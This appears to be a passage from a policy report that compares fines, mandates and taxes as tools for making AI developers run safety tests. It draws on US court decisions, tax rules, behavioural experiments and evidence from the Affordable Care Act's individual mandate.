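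*Massey* also illustrates how little the duty of loyalty can achieve. Managers at Massey, a coal company, believed that they understood mining better than the safety authorities did, and the board knew this. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, the company accepted regular accusations of safety violations as ordinary. In April 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 miners. The safety mandates and the duty of loyalty both applied, but Massey behaved much as if violations merely carried a price.

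*In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (2011), a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, reports that Strine thought the shareholders' oversight claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss. The claims were still too small to matter in the $8.5 billion merger the shareholders were challenging. To succeed, the shareholders would have had to show that independent directors knew they were failing in their duty, which courts regard as one of the hardest claims to prove in company law. Damages also go to the company for its own losses, not to the public. A developer that paid California $1 million for skipping a $10 million test might have lost nothing that shareholders could recover.

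The duty also depends on where a developer incorporates. Alphabet and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was first incorporated in Nevada. Allen Matkins' *What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong In Massey Energy Co* quotes an essay by the law professor William Moon that calls Nevada and the Cayman Islands "corporate lawbreaking havens". Developers can therefore weaken this consequence of a mandate by reincorporating elsewhere, though they would still owe the fine.

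### When a penalty is a tax

American courts do not always accept a legislature's name for a payment. The leading case is *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, about the 2010 law that required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a "penalty". The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Congress could not impose the requirement under its power to regulate commerce but could under its power to tax (SCOTUSblog, *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, 2012).

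*Key Excerpts from U.S. Supreme Court Opinions on Affordable Care Act* (Bau, 2012) reproduces Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning. On this reading, the law taxed going without insurance, just as the government taxes buying petrol, and did not command anyone to buy insurance. Roberts added that people who chose to pay had fully complied with the law.

The label did matter for when the challengers could sue. A federal statute usually requires people to pay a tax before they can challenge it, and then sue for a refund, as the Supreme Court (2012) noted. Because Congress had called this payment a penalty, the statute did not apply and the challengers could sue before anyone had paid.

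Roberts treated the payment as a tax partly because it usually cost less than insurance, did not depend on intent, and went to the ordinary tax authority. These features also make paying an acceptable choice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Individual Mandate for Health Insurance Coverage* (2020) explains that the government could take unpaid amounts from tax refunds, but could not seize people's property or prosecute them for failing to pay. Congress reduced the payment to zero from 2019 but left the requirement in the statute, creating an unusual case of a legal command with no penalty for disobeying it.

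Congress would need the taxing power less for AI than it did for health insurance. The insurance requirement failed under the commerce power because it compelled people to buy something, whereas frontier developers are already in business. Congress could therefore choose between an order and a tax on other grounds. California's legislature has a reason to prefer a fine, because the state constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house for a new tax but not for a penalty for breaking the law.

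### Who can collect, and when

A federal agency may find a tax easier to collect than a fine. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in many civil cases, and the Supreme Court applied it to civil penalties in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had imposed a $300,000 penalty for fraud through its own proceedings. The court held that the defendants were entitled to a jury because the penalty was meant to punish and the offence closely resembled fraud under traditional judge-made law. It listed revenue collection among the matters the government can settle without a jury.

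*Jarkesy* narrowed but did not overturn a 1977 decision that let an agency impose penalties for workplace safety violations without a jury. The workplace safety duties in that earlier case had no equivalent in traditional law. A duty to test an AI model is more like those duties than like fraud, while a ban on false statements about safety is closer to the fraud in *Jarkesy*. A future federal AI law could therefore require juries for some breaches and not for others.

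Two years later, in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), the Supreme Court described a way for agencies to keep issuing penalties. The telecoms regulator had assessed about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon over their handling of customers' location data. The court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one because the orders did not oblige the companies to pay. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department may sue within five years and must prove the case afresh to a jury. In the meantime, no interest accrues, and the regulator can't hold the unpaid order against the company.

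The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait to be sued, and that the Justice Department may decline to bring some of the cases. Both would lower the expected penalty. If an agency catches 60% of untested releases and the department sues and wins in half of those cases, the chance of paying falls from 60% to 30%. Delay reduces the cost further. For a company that earns 10% a year on its capital, a $50 million fine due in five years is equivalent to paying about $31 million today.

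Stop orders avoid the jury problem because judges have historically decided on injunctions and similar orders without juries. The amendment does not bind state courts or the European Commission, so it does not obstruct the AI laws now in force. It would affect a new federal regulator with the power to fine.

### Deducting a tax but not a fine

Fines have an advantage over taxes of the same size because they usually cost a company more after deductions. A company can usually deduct a tax on its business activity from its taxable income, but section 162(f) of the US tax code generally denies a deduction for payments to a government over a violation of law, with exceptions for restitution and the cost of coming into compliance.

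At the federal corporate rate of 21%, a profitable developer that deducts a $50 million tax saves $10.5 million in income tax, so the tax costs it $39.5 million. A nondeductible fine of $50 million costs the full amount. To match the fine, Congress would have to set the tax at about $63.3 million.

This difference in deductibility can change whether a developer tests. Testing is normally a deductible expense, so a $20 million test costs $15.8 million after tax. For the ten developers in the earlier example, an expected fine of $15 million therefore makes it worthwhile to run a test that costs up to about $19 million before tax. If the tests for the four larger models cost $18 million instead of $20 million, all ten developers would test under the fine. Under a deductible tax of the same expected size, those four would still pay the tax rather than test, because the deduction lowers the cost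 of the tax and the test by the same proportion.

A developer without taxable profits gets no immediate benefit from a deduction, although it can carry losses forward to later years. Congress can also make a tax non-deductible, as it did with the 1% tax on share buybacks.

### Which differences reach a frontier developer

| Legal difference | Developers it reaches | Support for an effect on compliance |
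|---|---|---|
| Fines are not deductible | Those with US taxable profits, under existing AI laws | Calculation from the tax code |
| Directors must oversee legal compliance | Those incorporated in Delaware, under existing mandates | Court decisions, with no measured effect |
| An agency may need a jury trial to collect a fine | None yet, as it depends on a new federal law | Court decisions and predictions about companies' responses |
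| A duty replaces the weighing of costs | Potentially the directors and staff of any developer | Philosophical argument |

The lost tax deduction is the easiest effect to calculate, and it is small under current state law. At California's maximum fine of $1 million, the deduction is worth $210,000, which would hardly influence a decision about a $10 million test. The directors' duties and the sense of obligation could matter much more at that level, because neither shrinks in strict proportion to the fine. But a board that wants to avoid liability can meet its duty with a reporting system that looks adequate on paper, and it is unclear from the court decisions how often boards do that.

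## Experiments that compare commands, fines and taxes

Experimenters can test whether a legal duty itself changes behaviour by giving two groups the same choice and the same payment, but telling only one group that the law requires the conduct. Any difference in behaviour between the groups is the articulation effect, the effect of presenting a payment as a fine for breaking a mandate instead of as a tax.

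Few experiments directly compare commands, fines and taxes. Others vary related factors, such as how much a rule requires, the reason given for a fine or when people pay. Almost all involve individuals making decisions about small or imaginary sums, so applying their results to a company that trains AI models takes some judgement.

### A mandate and a tax of $700

The most direct test concerns the US health insurance requirement and was run before it took effect. Between December 2011 and November 2012, Ericson and Kessler (*The Articulation Effect of Government Policy*, 2013) asked 1,670 US residents under 65 to imagine they had lost their health insurance. In this scenario, they could either buy one policy, as good as the cover members of Congress get, for $3,000 a year, or stay uninsured.

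One randomly chosen group read that the government would mandate that everyone buy insurance or pay a fine of $700 a year. The other group read that the government would recommend insurance and charge people without it an "uninsurance tax" of $700 a year. Both groups knew what the government wanted and would lose the same sum by staying uninsured, but only the first faced a requirement. Only the first group's description used the word "fine", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the requirement from the effect of that word.

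Participants rated their chance of buying on a seven-point scale, first at $3,000 and then at $2,000. The two prices allowed Ericson and Kessler to express the effect of the wording in dollars. In their model, a person buys insurance if

v(*a*, 1) − v(*a*, 0) > U(*w* − *f*, 0) − U(*w* − *p*, 1).

*U* is the person's ordinary satisfaction, which depends on wealth *w* and on whether they have insurance (1) or not (0). The premium is *p* and the penalty is *f*. The new term, *v*, is a moral motive that depends on *a*, the way the government describes the policy. The right-hand side is the same for a mandate and a tax, so if more people buy insurance under the mandate, the difference must come from *v*.

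| Survey wave | Participants | Change in the chance of buying under the mandate, compared with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| First and second, from December 2011 to about March 2012 | 263 | +10.2 percentage points |
| Third, 27 and 28 June 2012 | 784 | −1.9 |
| Fourth, 31 October to 8 November 2012 | 623 | −1.1 |

In the first two waves, people facing the tax put their chance of buying health insurance at 49% on average, and the mandate raised it by about a fifth. The published paper, *The articulation of government policy* (Ericson and Kessler, 2016), compares this increase to the effect of a $1,000 cut in the annual premium. The exact estimate was $1,175, because a $1,000 rise in the premium lowered the chance of buying by only 8.7 percentage points.

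Suppose someone values the insurance at $2,000 a year, but it costs $2,300 more than the $700 tax. They pay the tax. If obeying a legal duty is also worth $1,175 to them, they buy the insurance. Without the duty, the government would have to raise the tax to about $1,875 to have the same effect on the whole group, assuming that people respond to a dollar of tax as they do to a dollar of premium.

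The mandate then lost its advantage. In March 2012 the Supreme Court heard arguments about whether the requirement was constitutional, and newspaper coverage rose sharply. Ericson and Kessler decided to run two more waves, and could not distinguish the effect of the mandate from zero in either.

They suggest two causes. The dispute may have damaged the mandate's legitimacy, or at least given people who still accepted it an excuse to ignore it. Or people may have learned from the dispute that the mandate and the tax cost the same, a point the mandate's defenders often made when arguing that it was constitutional. The data fit both explanations.

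The true effect may also have been small all along. The early result comes from only 263 people, and its margin of error runs from about 2 to about 19 points. The drop between the early and later waves is statistically significant, but Ericson and Kessler could randomise only the wording, not the controversy, so the drop may reflect some other change in the participants or the times between March and June.

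To find out why the mandate worked at first, Ericson and Kessler asked participants how likely a neighbour would be to buy insurance, how much help an uninsured patient deserved and how socially appropriate it was to be uninsured. Adjusting for the answers reduced the mandate's early advantage only to about 8 points. They attribute the remainder to a sense of obligation to obey the law, but they inferred this by elimination and did not measure obligation directly.

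Nobody in the experiment bought insurance or paid anything. Ericson and Kessler argue that this matters less than usual, because people who answer hypothetical questions tend to overstate what they would pay, and they would do so in both groups. This argument fails if people overstate their obedience to a mandate more than their response to a tax, which is plausible because telling a researcher that you would follow the law doesn't commit you to doing so.

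### Following a rule without weighing it

Raz's theory predicts, more specifically, that people who accept a rule stop weighing the reasons for and against it. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) tested this in *Norms as obligations* by observing whether people looked up information that would help them decide.

The experiment recruited 784 US residents online and paired each one with a passive partner. The decider could choose option A and earn 60 cents, or option B and earn 50 cents. A coin toss had already selected one of two versions of the game. In one, the partner received 10 cents if the decider chose A and 50 cents if the decider chose B. In the other, the partner's amounts were swapped. Before choosing, the decider could find out which version they were playing.

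Some deciders received no guidance, some saw a written request from the experimenters to choose A, and others saw a request to choose B. The experimenters gave no reason for the requests and reminded people that they were free to ignore them.

Without a request, 32% of deciders looked up their partner's payoffs. With a request, 25% did, whether it told them to choose the more profitable option (A) or the less profitable one (B). People who weighed the request against its cost should have looked more often when it told them to choose B. Many deciders also did as they were asked. Among those who didn't look, about 86% chose A without a request, 97% when asked to choose A and 35% when asked to choose B. Some deciders followed the request to choose B after learning that it would leave both players worse off.

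Hoeft and colleagues infer that a fine should secure more compliance than a tax because a fine, unlike a tax, establishes an obligation. Their experiment included neither a fine nor a tax, and it used a request from an experimenter in place of a law. They argue that real law should have a larger effect because it has more authority. The effect might also be smaller, because people who sign up for a study often want to please the researcher, and companies may have no such wish to please a regulator.

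The drop from 32% to 25% is also modest and barely statistically significant, and Hoeft and colleagues did not preregister their predictions. In half of the games, they charged deciders one cent to look up the payoffs, which cut the share who looked from 37% to 18%. This charge reduced looking far more than the request did.

Hoeft and colleagues point out that blind obedience to a badly designed rule can lead to bad outcomes. If staff at an AI developer treated rules this way, they might assume that a model is safe once it passes a legally required test, and stop looking for dangers that the test does not cover.

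### Duties with sanctions too small to deter

When the maximum penalty is as low as California's, compliance with a duty depends on motives other than money. Economists have created similar duties in laboratory experiments.

In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) put 102 students at the University of St. Gallen into anonymous groups of three. Each student received 20 points to keep or put into a common pot. Every point in the pot earned each member half a point. A student who contributed all 20 points would get only 10 of them back, although the group would gain overall.

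The rule required students to contribute everything they had. A mild version deducted 4 points from anyone who contributed less, which was smaller than the 10 points a student gained by keeping everything. A severe version deducted 14 points. Some students had the rule imposed on them, while others voted on it first.

| Average contribution, as a share of the maximum | No rule | Mild rule | Severe rule |
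|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter decides | 30% | 38% | 93% |
| Group votes | 22% after rejecting the mild rule, 15% after rejecting the severe one | 64% | 96% |

The mild rule had no statistically significant effect when the experimenter imposed it, but groups that voted for it contributed about three times as much as groups that voted it down. Even students who voted against the rule contributed 68% when it passed and 23% when it failed, much like those who voted in favour, so the difference did not arise just because the groups that passed it had more cooperative students.

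The vote seems to have worked by changing what students expected of one another. Students expected the other two members to contribute about a quarter of the maximum if neither supported the rule, and about 95% if both did. Students who expected more from others also gave more. In *Tax compliance depends on voice of taxpayers*, Casal, Kogler and colleagues (2016) also found that people complied more when they had a say in what they contributed and how the money was distributed.

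Tyran and Feld's imposed rule only weakly resembled a legal command. They used neutral language, so a student who broke it saw a "deduction" from their points rather than a punishment. The disappointing 38% is therefore better evidence about small charges than about small fines that come with a clear statement of wrongdoing.

An industry code that most developers have publicly accepted would be closer to the vote in the experiment than a law like California's, which lets each developer write its own safety framework. A developer that writes its framework alone learns nothing about what its rivals will do.

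### Obligations that fade

A stronger statement of duty seems to help at first. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch (2011), in *Asymmetric obligations*, told 156 students in Bonn that they were "obliged" to contribute a minimum to a joint project. The students played in fixed pairs for ten rounds, with 100 units each per round. The minimum was 80 units for some students and 20 for others.

The sanction was deliberately weak. Each unit a student contributed cost them 0.4 units after their share of the project's returns. The computer checked each student with a probability of one in twelve and deducted 1.2 units for each unit below the minimum, so the expected fine was only 0.1 units per unit of shortfall. Students who exceeded the minimum could earn a reward at the same rate, so the incentive to give one more unit was the same in every group. The groups differed only in the minimum contribution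 they were told to make.

In the first round, pairs with the high minimum contributed 150 of their 200 units, and pairs with the low minimum contributed 106. The gap then closed, and over all ten rounds the averages were 117 and 103, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch contrast this with earlier work in which the effect lasted. One such experiment, *Law and Behaviours in Social Dilemmas*, found that a higher required minimum raised average contributions when the incentives stayed the same.

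By the tenth round, about half of the students who were supposed to give 80 units gave less than 20, compared with only about 30% of those with the 20-unit minimum. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch suggest that disobeying feels equally bad however little a person gives, so someone who has already decided to disobey has no further reason to give anything. If they are right, a demanding duty with a weak sanction can eventually achieve less than a modest duty.

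Frontier developers resemble these pairs in that they release models repeatedly and can see some of what their rivals do. A developer might run every promised test in the first year of a new law, then run fewer after seeing a competitor skip one without consequence.

Publicity may slow that decline. Tsikas (2021), in *Bringing tax avoiders to light*, found that people cooperated more in a game of this type when the experimenter described free-riding as socially harmful tax avoidance. Mentioning taxes alone had no effect. Cooperation soon fell even with the moral description, unless the experimenter revealed who had not contributed. Disclosure worked with or without the moral description. A penalty for a publicly disclosed breach of an AI law might therefore sustain compliance better than a confidential settlement or tax bill of the same size.

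A rule's effect also depends on the incentives people face. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch report that Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter compared games in which players always gain by cheating with a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. Rules with weak sanctions changed behaviour only in the second kind of game, where they helped players settle on the same choice. A duty to test AI systems could therefore increase testing considerably by itself if developers prefer to test as long as their rivals do, but probably not if each would rather skip the test whatever the others do.

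Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. According to Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch, Patricia Funk found that when Swiss cantons abolished the legal duty to vote, turnout fell significantly only where the duty had carried a symbolic fine. This suggests that even a token fine can make people take a duty seriously. Traxler's *Can Moral Suasion Effectively Induce Compliance with the Law?* describes a large field experiment in Austria that sent letters to people who might be evading the television licence fee. One letter warned of financial and legal consequences, another appealed to morals, and a third said that most people paid. Only the warning significantly increased compliance.

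The Austrian recipients were suspected evaders, so many of them had probably already ignored the duty. That makes the result more relevant to AI safety, because a law is most useful when it changes the behavior of developers that would not have tested voluntarily.

### What laws do to opinions

A law could also work indirectly, by changing what people consider acceptable. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) tests this using legal thresholds. A drinking age, for example, separates two nearly identical acts, one legal and one illegal. If people judge the illegal act much more harshly, the law is a likely reason.

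Their experiments covered 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China, with money at stake for the answers. The law shifted people's judgements. *Law and Norms*, an earlier version by Lane and Nosenzo, concluded more cautiously that laws often, but not always, influence norms. AI laws also rely on thresholds, so they might similarly affect how people judge developers just above or below them. However, the experiments measured opinions, not whether people obeyed the law.

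A 2025 experiment on a law that binds companies found no such effect. Germany's Supply Chain Act requires large firms to look for human rights abuses and environmental harm among their suppliers. In *The expressive function of legal norms*, Engler, Gleue and colleagues told some of 1,017 German citizens about the act, then let everyone buy socks with or without a label certifying fair production. Those who were told knew more about the law, but they were not willing to pay more for the labelled socks, and their views about what one ought to buy did not change.

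This careful study used a representative sample, real purchases and a preregistered plan, but it tested a spillover effect on shoppers, not whether companies complied. For AI, it casts doubt on the hope that customers will start to favour safer developers just because a law requires safety testing.

### When a fine becomes a price

A payment can also weaken an existing duty. The best-known example comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by a fixed time, but some came late. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

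Lateness rose in the centres with the fine and settled at almost twice its earlier level. After twelve weeks the centres dropped the fine, but lateness stayed high.

One explanation is crowding out. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting may have come to see the extra time as a service they had bought. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that involves no guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. They could infer from the small fine that nothing worse was likely. A statutory maximum of $1 million could similarly reassure an AI developer that had feared a more drastic response.

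The day-care study supports a narrower conclusion than the one people often draw when they cite it against fines in general. The fine was tiny, so the result doesn't imply that a large one would backfire. The study also did not compare a fine with a tax, because no centre charged parents under a rule that made lateness acceptable. Parents had a duty to be on time throughout the study. The change was a small payment for lateness, which may also have changed what being late meant.

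Later experiments have deliberately varied what a fine means. Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca, in *A fine is a more effective financial deterrent when framed retributively*, told students that they would lose their £2 participation fee if they arrived more than 15 minutes late for a study. One notice presented the loss as punishment for the inconvenience latecomers cause, and another as compensation for the cost to the research project. About 80% of students arrived on time after the punishment notice and 60% after the compensation notice. Only the punishment wording improved punctuality compared with no fine. Fines also worked better when students expected to pay them in public.

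This is probably the best evidence from real behaviour that the same payment can have different effects as a penalty and as a charge. Governments often justify environmental taxes as payment for damage, which resembles the compensation notice, the less effective of the two. But the notices also described the harm differently. The punishment notice stated that latecomers would cause large inconvenience, while the compensation notice said only that lateness might hamper the session. Some students who read the punishment notice may simply have learned that lateness did more harm than they had thought.

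*Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) reports an apparently opposite result. In an online game, 201 people could take points from another player for a fixed cost of 100 points (50 pence). One group had to pay before taking anything, as with a fee, and the other paid afterwards, as with a fine. Paying in advance reduced the average amount taken, while paying afterwards had no significant effect overall.

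Participants never saw the words "fee" or "fine", and neither version described taking points as forbidden. The experiment therefore tests the effect of timing and does not show whether a duty to comply matters. All participants received their actual money at the end, so the advantage of advance payment did not come from the financial value of delay. Timing is one of the practical differences between taxes and fines, since a government could collect a tax on an untested model before its release, whereas a fine usually follows an investigation.

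Penalties also led some of Teixeira's participants to stop taking points altogether, but those who still took them took more than before. People judged it more acceptable to take a large amount once there was a penalty, as if someone who had paid might as well get full value. A flat charge on untested releases could have a similar effect on a developer that has already decided to pay.

An experiment on liability gives further reason to doubt that a duty has special power to change behaviour. In *Laws and Norms*, participants could benefit themselves in ways that might harm strangers. Under strict liability they had to pay for any harm, which works like a price. Under a negligence rule they paid only if the act did more harm than good, which is closer to a fine for wrongdoing. Both rules encouraged considerate behaviour, even when enforcement was too weak to deter, but strict liability appeared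 to do so more, possibly because it covered more of the harmful acts. Still, if people were responding mainly to the label of wrongdoing, the negligence rule should have had the stronger effect.

*Fines as enforcers’ rewards or as a transfer to society at large?* (2022) found that the same expected fine deterred people more when enforcement agents kept the proceeds.

### From individuals to companies

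Few studies in this literature test managers or compliance officers. The experiments described here used students, online workers, parents and households. Thomas and Diamantis (2022) argue that corporations regard even criminal sanctions as a cost of doing business, but they make a legal argument and do not test it with an experiment.

The articulation effect is probably weaker in companies. If Ericson and Kessler's participants stopped responding to the mandate because they had learned that it cost the same as the tax, companies may never respond to it, since a developer's lawyers and finance staff can compare the two as soon as a bill passes. In that case, the later survey waves, which showed no effect, may be a better guide to companies than the early ones.

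Legitimacy could also be a problem. A developer can use the dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws as an excuse to treat a state mandate as optional, much as some survey participants may have done in 2012. A federal statute with broad support would offer less of an excuse.

However, companies act through employees, who may react to a duty much as the participants did. An engineer might accept a manager's decision to pay a lawful tax and release a model untested, but refuse to skip a test that the law requires, or report the company for skipping it. This is the most plausible way for the articulation effect to affect an AI developer. It depends on whether employees who feel obliged can influence the release, which none of these experiments examined.

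The sums are also very different. In the insurance survey, the duty was worth about $1,175 to a person facing a $700 penalty. The data don't show whether its value would grow with the sums at stake. If disobedience causes a fixed amount of emotional discomfort, as Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch suggest, a saving of $10 million could easily outweigh it.

Even on a generous reading, the label has a limited effect. In the example of ten developers, six tested when the expected penalty was $15 million. If the full ten-point effect from the early survey waves carried over, one more developer would test under a mandate than under a tax of the same expected size. In Tyran and Feld's game, by comparison, raising the imposed deduction from 4 points to 14 increased contributions by 55 percentage points, because the larger deduction made it unprofitable to break the rule.

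## The US health insurance mandate with and without its penalty

The survey experiment on health insurance used a hypothetical mandate, but Americans have been subject to a real one since 2014, under the Affordable Care Act (ACA). The penalty, which people reported on their tax returns, rose until 2016. It has been zero since 2019, but the duty to have insurance stayed in the statute. If a legal duty affects behavior even without a penalty, some of the people who had bought insurance because of the mandate should have kept it after the penalty fell to zero.

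Few changes in law come this close to separating the effect of a legal duty from the effect of its penalty. The separation is still imperfect, because the mandate took effect alongside new subsidies and new rules for insurers, and many people never learned what Congress had removed.

### What people owed and what they paid

The penalty for a full year without insurance was either a flat sum for each adult, with half as much for each child, or a percentage of income above the tax-filing threshold, whichever was larger. The penalty was capped at the average price of a "bronze" plan, the cheapest standard type. In 2016 a single adult earning $30,000 owed the flat sum of $695, and one earning $50,000 owed about $991. Fiedler (2018), in *How Did the ACA's Individual Mandate Affect Insurance Coverage?*, puts the average premium for individually bought insurance that year at $4,425. For someone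 without a subsidy, paying the penalty was usually much cheaper than buying insurance.

The table uses figures from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, compiled by Ashe in *Households Earning $75,000 or Less Paid Majority of Individual Mandate Penalties*.

| Tax year | Flat sum per adult | Share of income | Returns reporting a penalty | Average penalty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
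| 2014 | $95 | 1% | 7.97 million | $212 |
| 2015 | $325 | 2% | 6.67 million | $462 |
| 2016 | $695 | 2.5% | 4.95 million | $732 |
| 2017 | $695 | 2.5% | 4.65 million | $788 |
| 2018 | $695 | 2.5% | 3.80 million | $835 |
| 2019 onwards | $0 | 0% | None | None |

The Congressional Research Service used a different IRS publication and counted 8.1 million, 6.7 million, 5.0 million and 4.6 million returns for the first four years, so the two series agree to within about 2%. A return can cover a whole family, so more people than this went without insurance and owed a penalty.

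The number of tax returns with a penalty fell by more than half in four years. Exemptions don't explain the drop, since the number of returns claiming one stayed close to 13 million through 2017. But the drop isn't a reliable measure of how compliance responded to a rising penalty, because the number of returns with a penalty also fell by 18% between 2017 and 2018, when the penalty did not change.

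Many uninsured people owed no penalty. The law exempted, among others, people with very low incomes, people whose cheapest available plan would cost more than about 8% of their income, and people with a gap in coverage of less than three months. Other people owed a penalty and did not report it. *Health Insurance and Mortality* (Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, 2019) reports that in 2015, 22.8 million returns did not show full-year coverage for everyone in the household. About 6.1 million of them reported a penalty and 11.3 million claimed an exemption. The other 5.4 million had done neither when the IRS made the count, though some reported a penalty later.

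The IRS could check who was insured because insurers, employers and government programmes had to report each person's months of coverage to it. Yet until the 2018 tax year it did not systematically reject returns that left the insurance question blank. It could also take unpaid penalties out of tax refunds. This power was stronger than it may seem, because about 85% of the people who paid a penalty for 2014 were still due a refund, according to California Healthline's *7.5M U.S. Residents Paid Individual Mandate Penalty, IRS Data Show*.

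As a result, people paid less than half the statutory penalty for each month without insurance, according to tax records examined in *Does the Individual Mandate Affect Insurance Coverage?* (Lurie, Sacks and Heim, 2021). A summary of the study on a blog page headed *Interview with Congruity CEO Justin Davis* (2021) puts the 2016 penalty at $45 a month in law and $20 in practice.

### CBO's formula

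The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of legislation for Congress, treated the mandate as a cut in the price of insurance. Someone who buys a policy avoids the penalty, so the policy in effect costs that much less. The size of the cut is

ΔP = *q*F + *n*.

F is the penalty and *q* is the chance that the government collects it, so *q*F is the expected penalty. The last term, *n*, is the dollar value of all non-financial factors, such as a willingness to obey the law or a belief that responsible people have insurance. It has much the same role as the moral motive in Ericson and Kessler's model. Minicozzi's *Modeling the Effect of the Individual Mandate on Health Insurance Coverage* presented the basis for the agency's estimates to its health advisers. The framework goes back to a 2010 CBO working paper by Auerbach, Holtzblatt and colleagues. That paper combined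 health economics with research on tax evasion, where the chance of detection matters, and with behavioural economics, where social norms and people's awareness of a rule matter.

If the IRS collects 44% of what the law prescribes, as the monthly figures for 2016 imply, a person subject to the flat $695 penalty faces an expected penalty of about $309. *The Effect of Eliminating the Individual Mandate Penalty* (Eibner and Nowak, 2018) reports that the economist Evan Saltzman estimated *n*, the "taste for compliance", or preference for obeying the law whatever the penalty, at roughly $67 a month, or $804 a year. Together, these amounts cut the effective price of a $4,425 policy by about $1,113, with most of the cut coming from the taste for compliance.

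The effect of Congress setting F to zero depends on what *n* represents. If it is respect for the law, the $804 should remain, because the law still requires insurance. But Saltzman (2018), in *Is the ACA's Individual Mandate Helpful or Harmful?*, noted that the same data fit a dislike of paying fines. A person who dislikes being fined will pay extra to avoid even a small penalty, but has no reason to do so once the penalty is zero.

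The Congressional Budget Office's *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate*, published in November 2017, predicted very similar results whether Congress repealed the whole mandate or removed only the penalty. The office expected only a small number of people to keep their insurance purely out of willingness to comply. In its analysis, non-financial motives increased the penalty's effect but did not substitute for it.

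### Testing the size of the penalty

If the expected penalty drives behaviour, people who face larger penalties should be more likely to buy insurance. The economists Molly Frean, Jonathan Gruber and Benjamin Sommers tested this with survey data through 2015. The penalty varied with income, and eligibility for exemptions varied with income and place of residence, so the economists could compare groups that were more and less exposed to the penalty. As Fiedler describes their results, coverage rose no faster in the more exposed groups.

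The mandate could still have raised coverage despite that finding. Suppose one uninsured person in twenty bought insurance simply because the law required it, whether the penalty they faced was $325 or $900. A comparison of the two groups would show no difference, even though the mandate had raised coverage in both. The method can detect a response to the amount of the penalty, the *q*F in CBO's formula, but a uniform *n* cancels out because it is the same in both groups. The method would also miss people who bought insurance to avoid the fine without knowing how large it was.

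Fiedler adds that people first filed tax returns with the penalty on them in early 2015, so they had little chance to learn the amounts during the years Frean and colleagues studied. Errors in survey respondents' reported incomes would make the comparison even less reliable.

Frean and colleagues attributed 24% of the growth in coverage in 2014 and 2015 to tax credits for buying insurance, and 36% to Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Their policy variables did not explain the other 40%. A general wish to comply could explain some of it, but so could advertising, publicity about the reform and the new rules for insurers.

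Saltzman found a similar pattern in about 2.8 million records from the insurance marketplaces of California and Washington for 2014 and 2015. The amount of the penalty made little difference, but the existence of the mandate led some people to enrol. Eibner and Nowak report that this response to the mandate itself was strongest among people with incomes below four times the federal poverty line. Most of them could also get subsidies, which began at the same time as the mandate, so an estimate for this group depends heavily on how well the model separates the effects of the two.

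### People too rich for a subsidy

Fiedler excluded the effect of the subsidies by studying people with family incomes above four times the poverty line ($47,080 for a single person in 2016). They could get neither Medicaid nor a tax credit. Between 2013 and 2016, the uninsured share of people under 65 in this group fell from 5.1% to 3.1% in one federal survey and from 4.9% to 3.8% in another.

Other rules changed for them along with the mandate. Insurers now had to accept every applicant and could no longer charge sick people more, which might have drawn in people whom insurers had previously turned away. Fiedler therefore looked at New York and Vermont, which already had such rules. Premiums there had fallen by about 3% after inflation, which should have left the uninsured share close to 4.6%, but it fell to 2.9%. The mandate is the most obvious explanation, since price and availability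 don't account for the drop.

The estimate for the whole country is much less certain than the result for this group. Fiedler assumed that the mandate caused four fifths of the decline, with advertising and similar influences causing the rest, and that it worked equally well on most uninsured people with lower incomes. On those assumptions, the mandate reduced the number of uninsured people in 2016 by 8.0 million, only 1.2 million of whom belonged to the group that Fiedler had observed. The estimate falls to 4.6 million if the mandate was half as effective at lower incomes and rises to 11.4 million if it was 50 percent more effective.

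Fiedler's estimate for the higher-income group also suggests that a sense of obligation added little to coverage. The penalty for this group was large, averaging about 40% of the premium. Earlier research on how buyers respond to price implies that a discount of this size would raise coverage by about 1.5 percentage points, and Fiedler attributed a rise of 1.3 points to the mandate. The financial incentive alone could therefore explain the whole rise. However, neither figure is precise enough to rule out a modest effect from a sense of obligation, and the calculation ignores imperfect collection of the penalty, which would make the financial effect smaller.

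### Tax records and letters

Tax records give exact incomes, so they allow a more precise comparison than surveys do. In states that had not expanded Medicaid, for example, people with incomes below 138% of the poverty line were exempt from the mandate. People just below such a cutoff are otherwise much like people just above it, so the mandate probably caused any jump in coverage at the cutoff. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

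A related method uses a bend in the penalty schedule. *Does a Larger Individual Mandate Penalty Increase Insurance Coverage?* (Sacks, Lurie and Heim, 2018) illustrates it with nearly 4 million tax returns from single people in 2016. The penalty stayed at $695 up to an income of $38,150, then rose by 2.5 cents for each further dollar. If people respond to the size of the penalty, coverage should start to climb faster at that income.

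A preliminary analysis by Lurie and colleagues found no such change in overall coverage, though individually bought coverage did change somewhat. Their finished study found clear responses both to becoming liable for the penalty and to an increase in its size, especially among men. The effects were fairly small, and smallest in the insurance marketplaces.

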